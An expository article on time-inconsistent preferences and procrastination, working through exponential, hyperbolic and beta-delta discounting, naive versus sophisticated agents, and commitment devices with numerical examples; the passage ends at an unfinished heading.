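# Delay, commitment and self-modification in agents with time-inconsistent preferences

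## What time-inconsistent preferences are

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when its later selves will predictably reject plans that it now thinks best. Its ranking of the options for a given date changes as that date gets close, even though it learns nothing new and its circumstances turn out as it expected. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), which they offer as common experience rather than a measurement. In February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people facing the same choice would put the work off and do the eight hours.

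Economists study time-inconsistent preferences to explain why people save less than they meant to, and why they sometimes pay for arrangements that restrict their own choices. Philosophers ask whether it can be rational to carry out a plan one no longer prefers. There is less work on what an artificial agent with such preferences would do if it could rewrite them.

### Discounting and reversals

Discounting a future benefit means giving it less weight the later it comes. A discount function D(t) gives the weight on a benefit t periods away, so a reward of size x due in t periods has a present value of D(t) × x. The standard function in economics is exponential, D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, each further period of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9.

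An exponential agent may be very impatient, but it never changes its mind merely because time has passed. If it must choose between X in t periods and Y one period later, it prefers X when δ^t X > δ^(t+1) Y. Dividing both sides by δ^t leaves X > δY, which doesn't depend on t, so the agent makes the same choice a year ahead, a day ahead and on the day itself.

The t drops out because every extra period multiplies the weight by the same factor. No other function of delay has this property, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and continuously reconsiders the plan. The consumer will confirm the original plan at every later date only if the weights fall at a constant proportional rate, which requires D(t) = k^t. This result concerns stationary weightings,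 which apply the same function of delay at every date. Weights tied to calendar dates don't cause inconsistency. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. If he values it because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if the weight depends on how far off the day is, it changes.

Hyperbolic discounting is the best-known alternative. It usually weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1+kt), where k sets the steepness, so the weight falls sharply at first and slowly later. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) work through a case with k = 1 and t in days. On Monday an agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent hopes it will wait. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate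 and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow halves its weight, from 1 to 1/2, but delaying it from tomorrow to the day after cuts its weight by only a third, from 1/2 to 1/3. To justify a day's wait, the later reward must therefore be twice as large as the earlier one if the earlier one is immediate, but only one and a half times as large if the earlier one is a day away. Thirty is 1.875 times sixteen, which falls between the two thresholds, so the hyperbolic agent plans on Monday to wait for the 30 but takes the 16 on Tuesday. An exponential agent with δ = 1/2 is also impatient, but it doesn't reverse its plan. It would value the two rewards at 16 and 15 on Tuesday and take the 16, which it would already have preferred on Monday, when the values were 8 and 7.5.

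### The β–δ model

Most economists who work on the problem replace the hyperbola with a simpler form. In period t the agent maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

where u_t is the utility of period t. The weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The parameter δ does the ordinary work of exponential discounting over the long run. The parameter β, which lies between 0 and 1, scales down everything that is not happening now, by the same proportion however far off it is. With β = 1 the formula is plain exponential discounting. With β below 1 the agent has a present bias, and the further β falls, the stronger the bias.

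In a lecture, the economist David Laibson (2018) sets δ = 1 and β = 1/2 to isolate the effect. At date t, the next two periods both have a weight of 1/2, so the agent would trade a unit of utility in one for a unit in the other. At date t+1, the first of those periods is the present and has a weight of 1, while the second still has a weight of 1/2. The agent now wants two units in the second period in exchange for one in the first.

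The table applies three weightings to the rewards of 16 and 30. The figures in the hyperbolic row come from Miller and Yampolskiy, and those in the other two rows are illustrative calculations.

| Weighting | Values on Monday (16 v 30) | Values on Tuesday (16 v 30) | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | 8 v 10 | 16 v 15 | Yes |
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 8 v 7.5 | 16 v 15 | No |
| β–δ, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 | 8 v 15 | 16 v 15 | Yes |

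An observer who saw only Tuesday's choice could not tell the three agents apart, because identifying a reversal also requires a record of the earlier preference.

The main reason to prefer β–δ to the hyperbola is convenience. As Laibson argued in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the form reproduces the hyperbola's high short-run and low long-run discount rates but keeps most of the exponential's mathematical ease. It also represents present bias with a single number, β, so a theorist can compare two agents who differ only in β. Its psychological fit is looser. *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, an essay on impulsiveness, attributes the form's popularity mainly to a wish for tractability.

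The approximation can misplace the time at which preferences reverse. A β–δ agent ranks any two future rewards by δ alone, so its ranking can flip only when the earlier reward becomes immediate. A hyperbolic agent's ranking can flip sooner. For example, suppose an agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) and must choose between 16 on one day and 21 on the next. Three days before the first reward, it values them at 4 and 4.2, so it plans to wait for the larger one. Two days before, it values them at about 5.33 and 5.25, so it now prefers the smaller one.

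### How the models developed

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential formula in 1937, in a paper on how to measure utility numerically. As Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he imagined a person spreading a sum of money over time, so that the pattern of spending would reveal how much each level of income was worth. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. He also noticed that his results stayed the same if the person discounted from each new date instead of from the start.

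Strotz, who credited Samuelson with alluding to the problem, studied the cases in which that sameness fails. He supposed that most people begin life with weights that overvalue whatever is near, and so keep putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow, which he called the "mañana effect". A person who foresees this can either bind their later self or settle for the best plan that their later self will follow. His evidence was everyday observation that fits the theory but doesn't test it, such as people joining the savings schemes known as Christmas Clubs despite poor returns.

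The β–δ weights came from a model of altruism between generations in Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), in which each generation gives its own consumption extra weight. The same mathematics applies if the successive generations are replaced by one person at successive dates.

Psychologists arrived at the hyperbolic discount curve through experiments with pigeons. In the experiments George Ainslie describes, birds with two keys to peck divided their pecks in proportion to the amount of grain each key delivered and in inverse proportion to its delay. This suggested that the value of a single reward might also fall in inverse proportion to its delay, and later work confirmed this. Ainslie then tested pigeons for self-control in *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974), offering them a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key and a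 larger amount later if they didn't. Most birds pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added an earlier key of a different colour that, if pecked, prevented the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds pecked this key consistently, and they did not peck it when it had no such effect.

That last condition rules out the possibility that the birds simply liked the coloured key. But three birds are a small sample, and they may have learned over many trials that an early peck brings more food, without predicting their own lapses. Ainslie then developed a general theory of human impulsiveness in *Specious Reward* (1975), and his later survey of the evidence persuaded Laibson that the animal results extend to people.

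In 1997 Laibson brought the two lines of work together. He modelled a single consumer with β–δ preferences who foresees the conflict and can put money into an asset that pays out only one period after the decision to sell. The lag keeps each self from spending the savings on impulse. Two years later O'Donoghue and Rabin applied the same preferences to a task that a person must do exactly once, and coined the term "present-biased preferences".

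### One person as a series of selves

Because a person's preferences at different dates conflict, theorists usually model the person as a series of selves, each of which controls behaviour for one period and has its own preferences about the others. The selves play a game against one another. This model doesn't require that a person really be many individuals, though Strotz did write that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and concluded that deciding which self's wishes should prevail is as hard as comparing the welfare of different people. O'Donoghue and Rabin think it natural in most situations to judge outcomes by what a fully informed person would want in advance, which amounts to setting β = 1. A present-biased self has some reason to object to that standard, but few of their comparisons rely on it, because in most of them one outcome is, roughly speaking, better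 from the standpoint of every self. An agent with conflicting preferences of this kind can still be rational in the economist's usual sense. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that at each date it can have a complete and consistent ranking of its options and choose the one it ranks highest.

What each self does depends on what it expects the others to do. A naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to have no present bias. A sophisticated agent predicts their bias correctly. A partially naive agent expects some bias but too little. In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) writes this agent's belief about its later selves' β as β̂, which lies between the true β and 1.

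The rewards of 16 and 30 illustrate the difference, again with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. On Monday a naive agent expects Tuesday's self to compare 16 with 30 and wait. A partially naive agent with β̂ = 0.8 expects a comparison of 16 with 24, so it also wrongly expects to wait. With β̂ = 0.52 it expects a comparison of 16 with 15.6 and correctly predicts that it will take the 16, although its belief about β is still slightly wrong. The agent wrongly expects to wait only if β̂ is above 16/30, or about 0.53. Whether a small error in self-knowledge matters therefore depends on the choice.

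Miller and Yampolskiy describe a person who wants to play video games today and clean a room tomorrow. A naive person trusts that they will clean tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes they put it off again. A sophisticated person might clean half the room now, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty after tomorrow. The promise is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises options a later self would otherwise choose. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. Besides costing money, such devices rule out sensible responses to unexpected events, and Strotz thought that this uncertainty explained why people do not bind themselves more often. A fully naive agent has no reason to use a commitment device, because it expects to behave well without one.

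A commitment device changes what the later self can do without changing its preferences. In self-modification, the agent changes its own preferences, beliefs or decision procedure. People can do little of this deliberately, though Strotz believed that parental teaching and social pressure sometimes turn a child's steep early discounting into constant-rate discounting. An artificial agent might have direct access to its own utility function, and Miller and Yampolskiy consider one that rewrites its discount weights so that later selves keep today's priorities. The rewrite has immediate drawbacks and later benefits, so the agent can postpone it like any other task.

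### Waiting, delay and never acting

Putting something off is often sensible. The task may get easier, its reward may grow, or the agent may be about to learn whether the task is needed. An agent with no present bias would also wait in such cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin use "procrastinate" only for waiting when one should act. Intention does not distinguish the two kinds of delay. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, a review of the psychology, reports a proposal to count only unintentional delay as procrastination, but notes that people arguably intend the delay when they choose it, even if they regret it later.

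Harmful delay may still have a limit. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, the person must do the task in the last period if it is still undone, so the worst outcome is doing it late and at a large sacrifice. A deadline can limit delay in this way, and so can harm from waiting that grows until even a biased self prefers to act.

Endless delay means postponing an act at every opportunity, even though the agent always judges doing it better than never doing it. Each day's self prefers acting tomorrow to acting today, and acting today to never acting. Tomorrow's self has the same ranking, so the agent never acts, which is the outcome every self ranks last. Each postponement seems to do little harm when the agent assumes it will be the last.

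We want to determine when an agent that relies on its later selves never acts. It may rely on them because it underestimates their present bias, and then predicting them more accurately might be enough to get the task done. But an agent could also predict its later selves perfectly, or have no present bias at all, and still leave the task to them because it assumes that whatever they choose will be good.

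## The view that delay comes from trusting one's future selves too much

The economist George Akerlof took more than eight months to send a parcel. He was living in India, where his colleague Joseph Stiglitz had left a box of clothes after a visit. Akerlof expected sending it to take an entire working day, according to Rediff's *The Nobel Prize and the India connection* (2013), which relays a Washington Post story. The New Yorker quotes him recalling that every morning he decided to send the box the next morning. He sent it only when he could add it to another friend's shipment to the United States.

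In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) described procrastination as a series of decisions whose small losses add up to a large one. On his account, a burden borne today seems greater than the same burden borne tomorrow, and the person wrongly expects to see things differently the next day.

The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, reduce the story to one inequality. Sending the parcel has a one-off cost c, and each day without its contents costs x. The sender inflates any effort due today by a factor b, which is greater than 1 and equals 1/β in the β–δ model. Sending the parcel today therefore feels like a cost of bc, while sending it tomorrow feels like c + x. The sender waits whenever

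(b − 1)c > x.

This condition doesn't depend on the date, so if it holds on the first day, it holds every day until the deadline, when the sender can't wait any longer. Suppose c is 100, x is 5 and b is 1.25. Sending the parcel today feels like 125 and sending it tomorrow feels like 105, so the sender waits. If the deadline is sixty days away, the total loss from delay is 300, three times the effort the sender was avoiding.

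Akerlof's model amounts to one with present bias and naive beliefs, although he did not describe this as a case of time-inconsistent preferences. Both are necessary, because the sender would have no reason to prefer tomorrow without the bias, and would realise that waiting today means waiting tomorrow as well if it were not for the false belief.

### A task that pays for ever

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, removed the deadline. In their model, a person can complete a task in any period at an immediate cost c, and then receives a benefit v in every later period, forever. A self with no present bias values these benefits at δv + δ²v + δ³v + …, which equals δv/(1−δ). Today's self multiplies this by β, because all the benefits lie in the future.

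A naive agent expects its next self to do the task straight away, so it compares two values:

- acting now: βδv/(1−δ) − c
- acting next period: βδ[δv/(1−δ) − c]

Waiting one period loses one payment of v, which today's self values at βδv. It also moves the cost from the present to the next period, which lowers the weight on it from 1 to βδ and so saves c(1−βδ). The agent therefore waits whenever

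c(1 − βδ) > βδv.

The total value of the task, δv/(1−δ), determines whether the agent wants to do it at all, but the decision to do it today depends only on the cost and a single period's benefit.

Suppose β = 0.8, δ = 0.99, c = 100 and v = 20, and each period is a day. Before present bias, the stream of benefits is worth 1,980, so the task has a long-run net value of 1,880. For today's self, acting now is worth 0.8 × 1,980 − 100 = 1,484, and acting tomorrow is worth 0.792 × 1,880, or about 1,489, so the agent waits in order to gain about 5. Tomorrow's self faces the same choice and also waits. The agent therefore never does the task, even though each of its selves would rather do it at once than never.

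When δ is close to 1, the inequality implies that the agent puts off any task for which v/c is below roughly (1−β)/β. With β = 0.8 that threshold is a quarter, so the agent never does a task whose benefits take more than about four days to match its cost, and this rules out many worthwhile tasks.

The agent delays indefinitely because it can always act tomorrow and expects that it will. In the illustration, a two-day wait would be worth only 1,474, less than the 1,484 from acting now, so an agent that could act only on alternate days would do the task today.

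### How a better option can stop all action

O'Donoghue and Rabin's main innovation was to give the person a menu of tasks, of which they may complete only one. The person uses different criteria to decide which task to do and when to do it. They choose the task with the highest long-run net benefit, after allowing for present bias. They decide whether to do it today by comparing its immediate cost with the benefit they would lose through a short delay.

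Suppose the agent in the illustration can do a small task that costs 50 and yields 15 a day. If this is the only task, doing it today is worth 1,138 and doing it tomorrow is worth 1,137, so the agent does it today. Now add a big task that costs 100 and yields 20 a day. Doing the big task today is worth 1,484, which is more than the small task's 1,138, so the agent prefers the big task. But doing the big task tomorrow is worth 1,489, so the agent waits. It never does the small task either, because every day it expects to do the big one the next day. Adding the big task therefore means the agent loses the small task's long-run net value of 1,435.

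This violates a basic axiom of economic choice theory, that adding an option should not change how a person chooses among the existing ones. The person would obey the axiom if they carried out their plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for any agent who is at all naive, and any menu from which that agent would complete a task, there is a further task that would make the agent do nothing if it were added. This task must have a higher long-run value than those already on the menu and a high cost relative to its benefit per period. Adding such a task cannot make a sophisticated agent do nothing.

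Their practical example is saving for retirement. A person has $10,000 in an account that pays 1% and knows of an easy way to earn 6%. Because retirement matters so much, the person resolves to search for the best account, which might pay 6.2%, but keeps postponing the search. As an illustration, $10,000 grows over thirty years to about $13,500 at 1%, $57,400 at 6% and $60,800 at 6.2%. Someone who never moved the money would lose about $44,000 by holding out for an extra $3,300.

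O'Donoghue and Rabin cite Madrian and Shea's (2000) study of one company's pension plan as consistent with such delay. Among employees with similar lengths of service, 86% took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 37% when they had to sign up. But employees who moved away from the default contribution tended to pick something close to it, and O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that procrastination does not easily explain this.

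The menu result assumes that the person can complete only one task. If moving the money to the 6% account takes no effort and the person can still switch to the 6.2% account later, they may well make the first move at once, as a stopgap. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect such quick fixes to make complete inaction less common, but also to make the thorough job less likely, because the person loses less from each day's delay once a stopgap is in place.

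### Why important goals may wait longest

With a single task, the model predicts roughly that people delay only over trivial things, because a larger benefit or greater patience makes a naive person more likely to act. But when there are several tasks to choose from, higher stakes also lead the person to plan something more ambitious. Ambitious plans usually take more effort to carry out, and the prospect of a large immediate effort causes the delay.

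O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with a fully naive person whose β is 0.6. One task is free and yields 11 a period, and the other costs 40 and yields 20 a period. They then raise the stakes, either by making the person more patient or by multiplying the benefits of both tasks. The table gives their outcomes, along with illustrative values calculated from their figures.

| Situation | Task the person plans to do | Value of doing it now | Value of doing it next period | Outcome |
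|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8 | Free task | 26.4 | 21.1 | Does the free task at once |
| δ = 0.9 | Costly task | 68 | 75.6 | Never does anything |
| δ = 0.8, benefits doubled | Costly task | 56 | 57.6 | Never does anything |
| δ = 0.8, benefits quadrupled | Costly task | 152 | 134.4 | Does the costly task at once |

Higher stakes can either cause delay or end it. When the benefits double, the person gives up a free gain of 22 a period because they always believe they are about to earn 40. When the benefits quadruple, the person would lose so much by waiting even one period that they act.

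The effect of patience is easier to predict when extra effort on a task always brings some extra benefit, but the return on it eventually shrinks towards zero. A person who is at all naive and sufficiently patient will then never do anything. As δ approaches 1, even a tiny improvement that lasts for ever seems worth a lot of work, so the person plans a very demanding version of the task. The benefit per period of that version is small compared with the effort it takes, so the person keeps putting it off. If there is a most productive version of the task, which further effort can't improve, then once the person plans to do that version, raising the stakes further only makes delay less likely.

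### How little naivety it takes

Few people are completely unaware of their present bias, so the explanation would be of limited interest if it applied only to those few. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore consider a partially naive agent. This agent believes its later selves will have bias β̂, and expects them to act as a sophisticated agent with that bias would.

In the example with c = 100 and v = 20, today's self will accept a one-day delay but not a two-day delay, so it puts the task off if it expects tomorrow's self to do it and otherwise does it today. It expects tomorrow's self to do the task immediately if c(1−β̂δ) ≤ β̂δv, which means β̂ ≥ c/[δ(c+v)]. Here that threshold is 100/118.8, or about 0.842.

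An agent with a β̂ of 0.85 overestimates its true β of 0.8 by only 0.05, but it never does the task. Each day it predicts that tomorrow's self will act, so it waits. If β̂ is 0.84, the agent predicts that its later selves would also be willing to wait a day, and so would act only on every second day. When it expects tomorrow's self to wait, it has to choose between acting now and a two-day delay, and it acts now. It therefore does the task by the second day at the latest. A sophisticated agent, whose β̂ is 0.8, behaves in much the same way.

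O'Donoghue and Rabin prove two general results about how much naivety it takes to make a person delay for ever. First, given any menu that includes a task the person would rather do now than never, a nearly sophisticated person completes a task. With some of these menus even a completely naive person acts, and with the others everyone whose β̂ is above some level below 1 delays for ever. Leaving aside a few knife-edge cases, endless delay in any particular setting therefore requires a minimum degree of naivety. Second, this minimum varies between settings and can be arbitrarily small, because for any β̂ above β, however small the gap, there is some task that the person will never do.

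Such a task needs a benefit for which today's self only just prefers to wait, so that a self with slightly less bias would only just prefer to act. For example, suppose β, δ and c are still 0.8, 0.99 and 100, but v is raised to 25 and β̂ is 0.81. Today's self values acting now at 1,880 and acting tomorrow at 1,881, so it waits. It believes that tomorrow's self will act, because that self will value acting immediately at 1,904.8 and waiting another day at 1,904.5. An error of 0.01 in the agent's belief about its own β is enough to keep it from ever doing a task with a long-run net value of 2,375.

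O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that economists could go wrong by assuming full sophistication, even if people are mostly sophisticated. The warning about method is fair, but the proof shows only that such tasks exist. The agent with β̂ = 0.81 would complete the task if v were 24 or 27, so an error that small causes endless delay only when the benefit falls in a narrow range. How often naivety causes delay in real life therefore depends on how naive people are, which experimenters have tried to measure.

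### How large the loss can grow

Endless delay leaves every self worse off than acting on the first day would. O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the harm as the long-run value lost, divided by the cost of the best task. By this measure, giving in to present bias once loses at most (1−β)/β, or 0.25 when β is 0.8. The agent in the illustration loses 18.8. The loss from endless delay has no upper limit, because a very patient agent can forgo a very large stream of benefits by continually putting off one unpleasant day.

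In these examples the agent at least avoids the effort of the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, show that a naive person may put effort into starting a project and then never finish it. Their projects have two stages and produce nothing until both are complete. The person is most likely to stall at the stage that takes more effort, so they may never start a project if the first stage is harder, and may leave it half done if the second is.

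Suppose the agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99 faces a project that requires effort of 110 in total and yields 20 a day once finished. If each stage requires 55, the agent completes the project in two days. If the first stage requires 10 and the second 100, it completes the first immediately but never does the second, which is now the same as the big task that it always puts off. Given the choice, the agent would prefer the uneven split, which it values at 1,479, against 1,470 for the even one. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that, in general, the wish to avoid effort today leads naive people to leave most of the work until later, which makes them more likely to start projects and abandon them.

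Kleinberg and Oren studied how bad such planning can get when a project has many steps. They represent a project as a graph in which each node is a state of progress and each link has a cost. The agent must travel from the start to the goal. At each node it looks for the remaining route with the lowest total cost, counting the next link's cost in full and multiplying the cost of every later link by β. It takes one step and plans again. The agent is fully naive, and δ is 1.

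In one of their examples, β is 1/2 and there are three routes, whose links cost 16, 2 and 2; 8, 8 and 8; and 8, 2 and 16. To the agent, the routes appear to cost 18, 16 and 17, so it sets out on the second. The second and third routes share their first link. After taking it, the agent judges the rest of the second route to cost 12 and the rest of the third to cost 10, so it switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, whereas an agent without present bias would have taken the first route, which costs 20.

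Losses are much larger when finishing gets harder with each delay. Kleinberg and Oren modify Akerlof's story so that waiting costs nothing, but each step multiplies the cost of finishing by μ, a number slightly smaller than 1/β. To the agent, finishing one step later seems to cost βμ times as much as finishing now. Since βμ is below 1, it always waits. With β = 0.8 and μ = 1.2, a job that would have cost 1 at the start costs about 38 after twenty delays. The ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost grows exponentially with the number of steps.

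In a later version of *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren prove that this construction is essentially the worst case. In a graph with n nodes, the agent's total cost is at most b^(n−2) times the lowest possible cost. They also prove that any large project in which this ratio is exponentially high must contain a large copy of Akerlof's situation, a chain of states in each of which the agent can either finish or put off finishing. They advise breaking up such chains with intermediate deadlines.

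They illustrate the advice with a student, again with β = 1/2, who must complete two projects in a three-week course. The effort in a week is 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and passing the course is worth 16. The student does no project in the first week. In the second week, leaving both projects for the last week seems to take 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 in effort, while doing one a week seems to take 4 + 4/2 = 6, so the student puts both off. In the last week the effort of 9 is immediate, but the reward is still in the future and is discounted to 8, so the student drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student finishes both.

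### Whether repeated failure would teach the agent

Akerlof made the same resolution on more than two hundred mornings. It seems an agent with that record should realise that it will not act tomorrow, and so act today. Even without remembering its failures, it could notice its present bias today and infer that tomorrow's self will probably be biased too.

O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that neither kind of learning happens. They acknowledge that this assumption is central and that endless delay is an artefact of a simple model. In practice, a deadline or the realisation that one's plans are futile would eventually end the delay. They suspect that people learn slowly about their self-control and don't apply the lesson from one task to the next. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

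In *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, Christensen and Murooka (2019) give a reason why the agent might never learn whether its later selves will have time-inconsistent preferences. Their agent starts out unsure and can find out for certain, but doing so takes one period and may involve disutility. The agent can therefore put off learning, just as it puts off the task.

This can happen even if learning is free. In the main example, the agent can do the task only after it has learned about itself. The task costs 1 and yields slightly more than 1.5 one period later. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a weight of 1/(1 + t/2) to anything t periods away. For today's self, the task is worth almost nothing if done now, about 0.083 if done next period and about 0.1 if done in two periods. Today's self would therefore like the task done in two periods.

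If the agent learns about itself today, it expects to do the task next period, provided its later selves are time-consistent. If it learns next period, it expects to do the task in two periods, which it prefers. When it thinks there is more than a 6/7 chance that its later selves will be time-consistent, it puts off learning, even though learning is free. If there is a final date, it learns in the last period that still leaves time for the task. Without one, a sufficiently confident agent never learns and never does the task. Its inaction never strictly contradicts its beliefs, because it can always tell itself that it had only expected to learn with some probability.

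Christensen and Murooka also apply the argument to a choice between tasks, such as a university degree and an apprenticeship. A person who knows about their inconsistency starts the apprenticeship now, because they realize they would never bring themselves to make the upfront effort the degree requires. A person who is overconfident about their future selves plans to go to university next year, and may never start either.

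The argument gives only partial support to O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, because agents put off free learning only under some kinds of discounting. A β–δ agent ranks any two future dates by δ alone, so it would rather do a worthwhile task next period than the period after, and has no reason to put off a free lesson. It will put off learning only if learning is like other unpleasant tasks with later benefits, for example because going over past failures takes effort or damages its self-esteem. Similarly, in the model in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson 2014), present-biased people who might forget a task also procrastinate over setting up a reminder for it.

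Christensen and Murooka also assume that people revise their beliefs about themselves only when they choose to, and that they can't commit themselves to later actions. They contrast their result with Ali's (2011). Ali assumes that people revise their beliefs automatically and can take up a flexible commitment device, and finds that they eventually learn exactly how much self-control they have.

The dispute is therefore about whether people have to make an effort to learn from their own failures or can hardly avoid it. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, offer some evidence that repetition helps. They gave students tasks with fixed deadlines and estimated that present bias was relatively widespread, but the students seemed to use their own self-control when they had several repeated tasks. They may have learned about themselves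 or just organised their work better, and unlike Akerlof they had a deadline after which they could no longer delay.

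## The view that foresight limits delay

A naive agent delays forever because every day it wrongly expects to act the next day, but a sophisticated agent can't keep making that mistake. If it expects to wait again tomorrow, it knows that waiting today will delay the task by more than a day, so it may act at once.

Strotz described two remedies open to a person with this foresight. They can bind their later selves, which he called precommitment, or consider only plans that those selves would carry out, which he called consistent planning. His epigraph is the passage in the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

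Binding commitments require enforcement, which may be hard to arrange. Laibson considers a consumer who promises an outsider to hand over part of next year's income to be locked away as savings, or else pay a penalty. When the year comes, the consumer would rather spend the money and will try to renegotiate. American courts wouldn't enforce the penalty, because they refuse to enforce penalties larger than the losses a broken promise causes, and the outsider loses nothing if the consumer fails to save. Laibson therefore assumes that consumers can't make such contracts and have to rely on assets that are slow to sell.

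A consistent plan needs no enforcement. To find the best one, Strotz had the person replace their true discount function with the exponential function that falls at the same rate at the present moment. For example, someone whose true weights are 1/(1+t) would plan as if they were e^(−t). Their true weight on a benefit ten periods away is about 0.09, but they would plan as if it were about 0.00005. They would stick to their plan, but they would give almost no weight to the distant future when making it.

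The economist Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this solution was defective, according to Tyson (2007) in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*. Strotz let each self rearrange consumption only within a brief interval, and held fixed the total for that interval and all later consumption. But a self that consumes more leaves less for its successors, who may then change their own plans. Economists came instead to study the game between the selves, in which each must predict how later ones will respond.

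Laibson looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, which is a set of strategies in which each self does the best it can by its own preferences, given its successors' strategies, no matter what its predecessors did. A self therefore can't get an earlier one to save by threatening to do something that it wouldn't want to do when the time came.

### Solving a task backwards

If a task has a deadline, one can find the equilibrium by starting with the last self and working back. O'Donoghue and Rabin do this in *Doing It Now or Later* for a person who goes to the cinema every Saturday but must miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and β is 1/2 and δ is 1. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the value of the missed film affects the timing.

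An agent with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The other two agents each compare the full cost of writing now with half the cost they expect if they wait. The table shows these comparisons.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Sophisticated agent's cost of waiting | Sophisticated agent's choice | Naive agent's expected cost of waiting | Naive agent's choice |
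|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 13 | – | Must write | – | Must write |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | Would wait | 6.5 | Waits |
| Second | 5 | 6.5 | Writes | 4 | Waits |
| First | 3 | 2.5 | Waits | 2.5 | Waits |

The sophisticated agent writes the report on the second Saturday and misses a film worth 5, while the naive agent writes it on the fourth and misses one worth 13. On the second Saturday, the naive agent delays because it expects to write the report a week later and miss the film worth 8. The sophisticated agent knows that if it delayed, it would put the report off again the next week and miss the film worth 13.

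The sophisticated agent writes the report on the second Saturday only because it doesn't trust its next self to write it. If it did, it would wait too. It still acts a week later than an agent without present bias would, because knowing about the bias doesn't remove it.

Foresight can even make an agent act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, with β again at 1/2. The paper will be worth 12 if they write it on Friday and 18 if they write it on either of the other days. The sport they would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is the best day, with a net value of 10, compared with 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But on Saturday the person would value writing the paper at 9 − 8 = 1 and leaving it until Sunday at 2.5, so they would wait. On Friday they foresee this and compare writing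 the paper that day, which they value at 3, with writing it on Sunday, which they value at 2.5, so they write it on Friday.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when someone must do an activity exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive person with the same preferences. If the costs are immediate, the sophisticated person is also never worse off in the long run.

### Delay without a deadline

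Foresight prevents endless delay even without a final date, when there is no last self to reason backwards from. In the earlier example, the task costs 100 and yields 20 a day for ever, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99. Today's self values doing it today at 1,484, tomorrow at 1,489 and in two days at 1,474, so it will accept a delay of one day but not two.

The selves can't all plan to wait, because a self that expected no one ever to act would do the task at once and gain 1,484. They can't all plan to act either, because a self that expected its successor to act would gain 5 by waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin explain that the plans must follow a cycle, and in this case the selves alternate between acting and waiting. A self due to act knows that its successor would wait, so it acts rather than accept a two-day delay. A self due to wait knows that its successor will act, so it waits. The agent therefore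 delays the task by at most one day.

The delay can be longer when the task is less rewarding. If the task yields only 2 a day, today's self values acting now at 58.4 and will accept a delay of up to 29 days. If today's self is due to wait, a sophisticated agent might not do the task for almost a month.

The cost of this delay is limited, however. Let V be the value of the benefits before present bias, and W = V − c the net value of the task. Today's self will accept a delay of d days only if

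βδ^d W ≥ βV − c,

which rearranges to

W(1 − δ^d) ≤ c(1 − β)/β.

The left-hand side is the long-run value lost to the delay. The right-hand side is the limit on the loss from giving in to present bias once, which is 25 in both examples. A one-day delay of the task that yields 20 loses 18.8, and a 29-day delay of the task that yields 2 loses about 24.8. The second loss is about a quarter of the task's long-run value of 98, so foresight doesn't always make delay trivial, but the loss can't keep growing as it does for a naive agent.

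This affects how much an agent would pay for a commitment device. Suppose the task that yields 20 a day becomes available tomorrow. If tomorrow's self is going to wait a day, today's self would pay up to about 15 to make it act, because today's self values the task at 1,489 if done tomorrow and 1,474 if done the day after. If tomorrow's self is going to act anyway, today's self would pay nothing. A naive agent sees no reason to pay, but it needs the device far more, because without it the agent loses the whole 1,880. Low demand for commitment devices is therefore weak evidence that people have no present bias, at least for unpleasant one-off tasks.

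### When foresight makes things worse

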